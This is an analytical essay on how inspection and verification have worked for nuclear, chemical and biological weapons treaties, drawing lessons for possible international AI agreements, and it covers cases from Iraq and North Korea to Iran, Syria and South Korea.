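Each year the agency draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. The weaker conclusion is that the nuclear material the state declared remained in peaceful use, and the stronger one is that all of its nuclear material did. The agency draws the stronger conclusion only if it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities, which does not prove that there are none. Hiroshima for Peace reports that for 2021, 72 states received the stronger conclusion and 105 received only the weaker one. Those 105 included 45 that had not given inspectors the wider access they need to look for undeclared work.

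If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, the agency's statute requires the Board to inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council can then order sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

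The IAEA cannot enter a country against its government's will, seize plutonium or close a plant. Safeguards are therefore designed to detect the diversion of nuclear material in time for governments to respond, and prevention depends on what those governments do. Safeguards may still deter a government that expects to be caught, but nobody can know how many weapons programmes were never started for that reason.

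### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. About twice a year they went to Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and accounted for its reactor fuel. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council required it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors found a secret effort that employed thousands of people, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered.

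The Iraqis had tried several methods of enrichment, including one that separated the isotopes with giant electromagnets. The Americans had used this method during the Second World War, but most experts considered it too inefficient to use again. The consultants of 1946 had worried about this kind of surprise. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the enrichment equipment away. In September, Iraqi guards held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents about the weapons programme.

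The declared fuel was still there, but after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a rushed project to extract highly enriched uranium from it and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. The Gulf War interrupted the project, and the agency learned of it only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide their history of safeguards at 1991. The agency then began to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1993 it started a programme of reforms, some of which it could introduce under existing agreements. The rest needed new legal powers, which governments could grant by signing an Additional Protocol. The Board approved the protocol's standard text in 1997.

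A state with an Additional Protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory analyse the dust. One microscopic particle can reveal how far someone enriched uranium in the room, sometimes years earlier. Additional Protocols are voluntary, but according to the IAEA, more than two-thirds of states with safeguards agreements have brought one into force.

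Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away. In March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors could not persuade the American government, and the United States and its allies invaded that month. Inspectors had missed a real weapons programme in the 1980s, but American investigators later confirmed that they were right in 2003.

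### North Korea's unexplained plutonium

North Korea was the first major test of the new approach. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped equipment to collect particles. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up in a sample shows how long ago the reprocessing took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 13 per cent in three years. The samples pointed to separate reprocessing operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

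North Korea had evidently separated more plutonium than it admitted, but the agency could not tell from the samples how much more. The amount might have been anything from grams to enough for one or two bombs. In February 1993, after seeing American satellite photographs, the agency asked to inspect two places at Yongbyon where it suspected North Korea had hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April.

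The United States persuaded North Korea in negotiations to suspend its withdrawal. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel before inspectors could select and preserve the rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the Yongbyon plants, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When the agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

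The agency had detected the problem within months of its first inspection, about fourteen years before the test. Other governments had far more warning than safeguards are meant to provide. They used it to negotiate a freeze that lasted for much of those fourteen years, but they did not get North Korea to give up its programme. The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images.

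### South Africa's production records

South Africa posed a different problem for inspectors because it had dismantled its bombs before they arrived. It joined the NPT in July 1991, accepted safeguards that September and declared its stock of nuclear material. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the country had built nuclear weapons. Inspectors then had to work out whether it had kept any highly enriched uranium.

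Inspectors reviewed the daily operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant, interviewed its staff, and estimated how much enriched uranium it could have made since the late 1970s. In early calculations, some uranium-235 appeared to be missing. After further work on the records and the plant's leftover uranium, the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. Inspectors also examined the buildings where engineers had made the weapons, and watched workers disable two shafts dug for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert.

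The government had destroyed many weapon design documents, so nobody could check every part of its account. But it had kept the production records, which mattered more for finding hidden uranium, and it let inspectors visit places it had no legal duty to show them. Although no inspector had seen the bombs taken apart, the case remains the best evidence that outsiders can verify the end of a weapons programme. Verification depended on the government having already decided to disarm and wanting others to believe it.

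### Iran after the 2015 deal

Iran's case combines undeclared plants, as in Iraq, with refused access, as in North Korea. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors found years of undeclared work, and in 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The deal gave inspectors far more access than a normal safeguards agreement. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally and allowed daily visits to Natanz, where electronic monitors measured the enrichment of the gas in the pipes. Inspectors could also monitor newly produced uranium concentrate and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Ordinary accounting covers nuclear material, so it would not detect centrifuges made for a hidden plant before they contained uranium.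 If Iran refused to open a suspicious site, the deal's dispute procedure was supposed to resolve the disagreement within 24 days.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops. Inspectors could still visit the declared plants and verify the uranium there. That access ended when Israel, and later the United States, bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on steps for resuming inspections that September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

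The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent just before the attacks. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Uranium at 60 per cent is close to weapons grade. At that enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Much of the stock was in tunnels at Isfahan. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium survived.

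Inspectors can now confirm very little about Iran's nuclear program. They have visited the undamaged power station at Bushehr, including in the three months before the Board's November 2026 meeting. Elsewhere they depend on satellite images, which can show bomb damage or vehicles near a tunnel entrance but not what is inside. The agency cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has stopped. Since 2021, it has not known how many centrifuges Iran has. Without the Additional Protocol, it also cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared plants.

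Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran blames the attacks for its refusal to let inspectors in. In a statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it said there was no solid guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". This danger is central to Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, and Iran has better reason than most states to take it seriously. But the agency lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage, and Iran has kept inspectors out of nearly all of those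 too. For years before the attacks, it had also failed to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 but put off the required report to the Security Council for more than a year. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the Board had repeatedly given Iran time to change course, but that this had not improved Iran's cooperation. The Board referred the case on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access. In November the four governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors return to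 the bombed sites.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of highly enriched uranium within a month, but it has been unable to check Iran's stock for about eighteen months. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms recorded before the war. A shortfall would not prove that Iran had hidden uranium, because the bombing may have destroyed or buried part of the stock. To determine what happened to the missing uranium, inspectors would need the kind of records and cooperation that South Africa gave them in 1993.

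## Bans with and without inspectors: chemical and biological weapons

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, but two other treaties each ban a whole class of weapon for every member. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for nearly twenty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members have broken that treaty too, but its inspectors have watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

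### What the biological treaty forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, but it left states free to make and store them. Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and now has 190 members, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

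President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought such weapons too unpredictable to be much use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States seemed to have little to lose if others cheated. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and Western officials doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. Britain had proposed letting the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but the superpowers left this out of the treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

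### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then expanded its weapons programme as the treaty took effect. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, to do much of the work. Some Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering, the field that Western biologists were about to pause, could produce better weapons. By most accounts the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

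Outsiders got their first strong clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a military laboratory in the city, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, was able to investigate in 1992. His team found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

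By then insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments privately pressed Moscow, and in 1991 the two sides visited a few of each other's sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, toured disused American facilities that December. He later wrote that until then he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He left for the United States in 1992. That same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military laboratories.

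Alibek's mistake also shows that without inspectors, a government that complies with a ban has no way to prove it. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The American government says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and outsiders cannot check that accusation either.

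### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1994 the BWC's members set up a group to strengthen the treaty. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), the treaty's small secretariat, the group was to consider "possible verification measures" and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. By 2001 it had a draft that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept occasional visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another member accused them of cheating.

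The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American laboratories working on defences against germ weapons. Both objections could be true, because a visitor might learn a company's methods without learning whether anyone meant to misuse them. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off in arms control generally. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American officials had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. The officials considered this defensive and therefore legal, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed.

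Some specialists now think that no system could verify the treaty, because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). But inspectors have caught a biological programme at least once. In 1995 UN inspectors compared Iraq's imports of nutrients for growing bacteria with what its hospitals could have needed, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. That July Iraq admitted that it had produced germs and toxins for an offensive programme. It admitted filling weapons with them only in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The Security Council had forced a defeated Iraq to give the inspectors powers that few governments would grant voluntarily.

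### How the chemical inspectorate works

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use and in a quantity that suits that use. But the treaty also gives inspectors something to measure, because it lists particular chemicals and sets amounts above which a government must declare the plants that make or use them. The strictest list covers substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total.

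The OPCW has about 500 staff. In a normal year its inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites they are entitled to check. At that rate they would visit an average site about once every twenty years, though they visit riskier sites more often.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The host may not refuse, although it may cover sensitive equipment and keep the inspectors out of the site for up to four and a half days after they arrive in the country. No member has asked for a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. An inspection that found nothing would help a cheating member look innocent, and the government that demanded it could expect a similar demand in return. A 1998 US law also weakened the procedure by letting the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

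The inspectorate's main achievement is verifying the destruction of declared stockpiles. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of it. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running. The United States destroyed the last of the declared agents in July 2023, sixteen years after the treaty's original deadline.

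### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 other countries had shipped them out for destruction. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. Syrian forces went on to drop chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, on several towns, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun.

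Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for that attack. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate, so the treaty's members voted the next year to let the OPCW name attackers itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 further sites might be connected with the weapons programme.

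Russia's case concerns much smaller amounts. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Less than six months later someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. A woman who found the discarded poison died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories confirmed the poison in both cases, and Russia denied responsibility. The treaty banned these agents as weapons from the start, but its members did not add them to its lists until 2019, so before then nobody had to declare plants that made them.

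### How much inspection explains

Inspection may not fully explain why the chemical weapons ban has the better record, because the two treaties also belong to different periods. The Soviet Union collapsed more than five years before the chemical treaty took effect, so the OPCW has never had to face a secret programme as large as Biopreparat.

Governments may have included monitoring only in the chemical treaty because they thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield. Trager (2022) gives this explanation in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. He also thinks both bans were easier to agree on than most, since some powerful countries had other weapons they considered better. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, likewise find that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to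 restrict it. On this view, the BWC lacks inspectors because most governments did not expect to need biological weapons or to face them.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, agrees that germ weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He goes too far in saying that they have been used only in two small attacks, because the Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War. The size of Biopreparat also shows that Soviet leaders saw some use in such weapons, so low military value can explain why Nixon gave them up but not why Brezhnev kept them.

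How easily the weapons can be hidden explains more of the difference between the two bans than inspection does. A chemical arsenal for a large war weighs thousands of tonnes and needs guarded depots. A biological programme can destroy its stocks and grow new ones from a small sample, so inspectors would have learned much less from watching the destruction. The chemical treaty's record supports this explanation, because the same inspectors under the same rules succeeded with large stockpiles and failed with quantities small enough for an assassination. They could also do little about chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own.

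Some governments also wanted to keep the option of making these weapons. The Soviet Union would probably have refused to join a biological weapons treaty that let inspectors into its laboratories, so insisting on inspections in 1972 might have meant no treaty. Inspections seem to have been most useful where a government had already decided to give up its weapons and needed to convince others that it had done so, as South Africa did with its nuclear bombs. In Syria, inspections gave other governments evidence of cheating but did not stop the chemical attacks.

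The BWC may have restrained many states even without inspectors. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on its meetings for two decades, gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not become widespread (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). Trager points out that scientists can no longer admit to working on them, which must make recruitment harder, but he concedes that nobody can be sure what governments would have built without the ban.

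### What writers on AI treaties conclude

In AI, as in biology, the same work can serve peaceful and harmful ends. Lewis recalls that earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries, whose equipment can also grow germs for weapons. He thinks governments would need to share a perception of the danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, before they could reach an agreement on AI. He sees no sign that China or Russia is ready for serious talks. Technical safeguards would not avoid this problem, because governments would have to consent to them too.

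Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI infeasible because AI has so many civilian uses. They would look for specific uses that states could ban in terms as simple as "no gas". Trager is more pessimistic about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. States expect these weapons to be more useful than germs or gas, and some will refuse the intrusive monitoring that a ban would require. He would therefore let a few states develop the most advanced kinds and enlist those states in stopping the spread, much as the NPT does.

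A different approach is to regulate something inspectors can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would determine which models, data and code the chips had run, then test those against agreed rules while keeping them confidential. This is closer to the chemical treaty's lists and tonnages than to the BWC's test of purpose, and it could fail as the lists did with Novichok, because a dangerous model that needed fewer chips would escape inspection. Baker and colleagues accept that checking compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the danger.

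They also want to interview staff and protect whistleblowers, and the Soviet case supports this. Pasechnik could explain what the laboratories were for, which was not visible in satellite photographs. But he defected about fifteen years after Biopreparat began, and an agreement on AI would need witnesses much sooner.

### Attempts to strengthen the biological treaty

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was unexpected, because the US government had resisted verification since 2001. Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". He also found that no specialist expected AI to solve the problem by itself, though it might help by searching public information for hints of secret programmes.

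Little followed. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, which Jean Pascal Zanders describes in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. The officials listed many uses for AI, such as helping governments fill in reports and screening DNA orders. The senior American speaker said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not explain how, and the delegation offered no working paper.

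The more substantial proposal came from the BWC Working Group, which the treaty's members set up in 2022. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommended a new group to develop measures for checking compliance. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, investigations of alleged violations, and perhaps a permanent agency. The draft also proposed enlarging the treaty's secretariat from four people to seven. But the new group would not have to report until the review conference after next, which Guthrie expects in 2032.

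Members failed to adopt the report in December 2025 and kept negotiating. By the end of August 2026 they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. The United States had questioned the references to legally binding measures, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts. Members also disagreed about export controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

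The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), António Guterres told delegates that AI was making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. The delegates had five days to agree on the rest of the report, and any one of them could block it.

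## Limiting spread: supply controls, security guarantees and force

The NPT, unlike the bans on chemical and biological weapons, treats its members unequally, so governments have backed it with export controls, promises of protection, threats and occasionally bombing. Far fewer states have built nuclear weapons than experts once expected. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty and its enforcers, and how much is because most governments did not want nuclear weapons badly enough.

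### Kennedy's forecast

President Kennedy made his forecast of up to 25 nuclear powers in March 1963, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a test ban. He replied, in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes a gloomier forecast from before he took office, when he saw signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964.

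In an essay for Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, traces the 1963 forecast to a secret Pentagon study. The study named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four eventually built them, though only China and Israel did so by 1973. The study omitted Pakistan and North Korea, which were poorer and less industrialised but later proved more determined. Most forecasters at the time assumed that a country able to build the bomb would do so.

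Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa, one of the ten, dismantled its weapons. The other nine still have theirs: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

These categories involve judgement. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, counts a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders look into acquiring them, and as "pursuing" them only if it has an active programme. Governments hide such programmes, so researchers disagree about when some began and whether others count. Another announcement of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17. With either figure, about half of the countries that explored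 the idea never started a programme, and more than a third of those that did start one stopped before they had a weapon.

### The treaty's bargain and the suppliers

Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and any member can leave on three months' notice. A member may also enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection, so it can come close to having a bomb without breaking the rules.

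France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out at first. Robichaud calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier".

Meanwhile, the nuclear powers and their allies were spreading the means to make a bomb. From the 1950s the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries through its Atoms for Peace programme, and other exporters competed for the business. In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosive containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters met privately in London and agreed to require safeguards on a common list of exports and to be especially careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

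Researchers disagree about how dangerous civilian nuclear trade is. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to acquire them, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that a civilian programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb. But it argues that such a programme also makes outsiders more likely to detect a secret weapons programme, and that the country has more to lose from sanctions if its power stations depend on foreign suppliers.

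Both effects can be real, because the second depends on suppliers being willing to use their influence. In Pakistan's case, they were not. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978, but by then Pakistan was working on enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

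### South Korea and Taiwan

An American promise to defend an ally reduces the ally's need for nuclear weapons, and Washington can threaten to withdraw the promise to stop the ally from building them. In 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee concluded that the United States might abandon his country, so he secretly set out to acquire nuclear weapons.

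*The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) reconstructs the American response to the program from declassified documents. In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior South Korean defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. By autumn American officials knew that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised against responding timidly, which he called "pussy-footing".

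South Korean officials said they wanted the plant only for research, and that Japan was doing the same. In October 1975 their ambassador in Washington argued that it was too small to make material for weapons. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki bombs, which the ambassador conceded was "devastating".

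The suppliers helped the Americans. Canada made its sale of a power reactor to South Korea conditional on the country joining the NPT, which Park's government did in April 1975. A French official said there was little money in reprocessing plants and France would not object if the buyer cancelled and paid the manufacturer's costs. South Korea ended its talks with France in January 1976, and according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park suspended the weapons programme that December under immense American pressure.

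Taiwan took longer. It had the same model of Canadian research reactor that India had used, and American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes confrontations in 1976, 1977 and 1978. Each time American officials or international inspectors found suspicious work, Taiwan's government denied wanting a bomb and promised to stop. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

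In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the CIA, disappeared with his family while on holiday. American officials visited the institute soon afterwards and found a shielded laboratory for handling radioactive fuel, which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut down the reactor before anyone had separated plutonium there.

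The United States had influence over both governments because it was protecting them, even as it threatened them. It also had to monitor both countries for years after each promise. South Korea could still reverse its decision. Burr cites South Korean estimates from 2017 that the country would need only six to nine months to make a testable device.

### Sweden, South Africa and the former Soviet republics

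Sweden had no formal allies and decided against nuclear weapons largely for domestic reasons. In the 1950s its military leaders wanted them to deter a Soviet invasion, and its engineers designed reactors that could supply plutonium. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb. The government postponed a decision while letting some research continue. By the mid-1960s many officers had also lost interest, because a nuclear arsenal would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Swedish planners may have assumed that the United States would help them in a war even without an alliance, so the prospect of outside protection may also have influenced the decision.

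South Africa's government built six nuclear bombs when it was isolated over apartheid and worried about Soviet and Cuban forces in Angola. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs were helping to keep the country isolated. He ordered the programme closed. Some observers suspect that white leaders also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black-majority government. Sanctions had not stopped South Africa from building the bombs, but the prospect of normal relations gave de Klerk a reason to dismantle them.

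When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 80 in Belarus. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Our World in Data does not count the three countries as having possessed nuclear weapons. All three had sent the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996, in return for economic help and written assurances.

Ukraine bargained hardest over giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine would have struggled to gain control of the warheads and maintain them, and might have faced sanctions or attack while it tried. But a government now asked to disarm in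 return for a similar promise has good reason to want something stronger.

### How much the treaty explains

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have sought nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but this does not prove that the treaty restrained them, because governments choose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes three kinds of members. Some had no interest in the bomb and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, then found it hard to proceed under inspection. In the third group, leaders wanted the bomb but had inherited a promise not to seek it, and could not leave the treaty without revealing their plans. Every government has a reason to claim it never wanted the bomb, so outsiders cannot easily sort members into these groups.

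Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 study that CSIS describes. They estimated how likely each country was to have joined the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked membership to less proliferation, and seven had found mixed results or no clear link.

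The method can match countries only on things researchers can measure, so hidden differences, such as a leader's secret wish for a bomb, could explain part of the sixfold difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that these hidden differences would have to be very large to reverse their result. Because there are few cases, reclassifying even a few countries can also change the findings. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, had already built a dataset that separates three stages on the way to a weapon, and Bleek wrote his paper partly to settle differences between such datasets.

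Sanctions failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and since the late 1970s they have rarely halted a programme already under way. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that they work mainly by discouraging governments from starting. A country that depends on American trade or protection expects to be punished and does not try, so the United States imposes sanctions mostly on the isolated regimes that care least about them. Counting only imposed sanctions therefore misses most of the successes. Miller supports this with data from 1950 to 2000 and with the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. In a discussion of his later book published by ISSF, Andrew Coe, who studies arms control, finds the case for American sanctions convincing.

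Individual cases provide evidence that the statistics cannot. South Korea joined the NPT while its president, Park Chung-hee, was seeking a bomb, so it was clearly a reluctant member. The treaty did not change Park's wishes, but it gave other governments a legal commitment to hold him to. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true, but partly because of luck, since war interrupted Iraq's secret programme and North Korea left the treaty before it tested a bomb.

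Lack of interest probably explains why most of the treaty's 191 members have no nuclear weapons, including many that could never have afforded them. It explains much less about the countries on the Pentagon's 1963 list. Several of them wanted nuclear weapons or seriously considered them, and stopped when a protector objected or when the disadvantages began to outweigh the benefits.

### Osirak and Iran

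Israel has used force to stop its neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israeli leaders said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for weapons.

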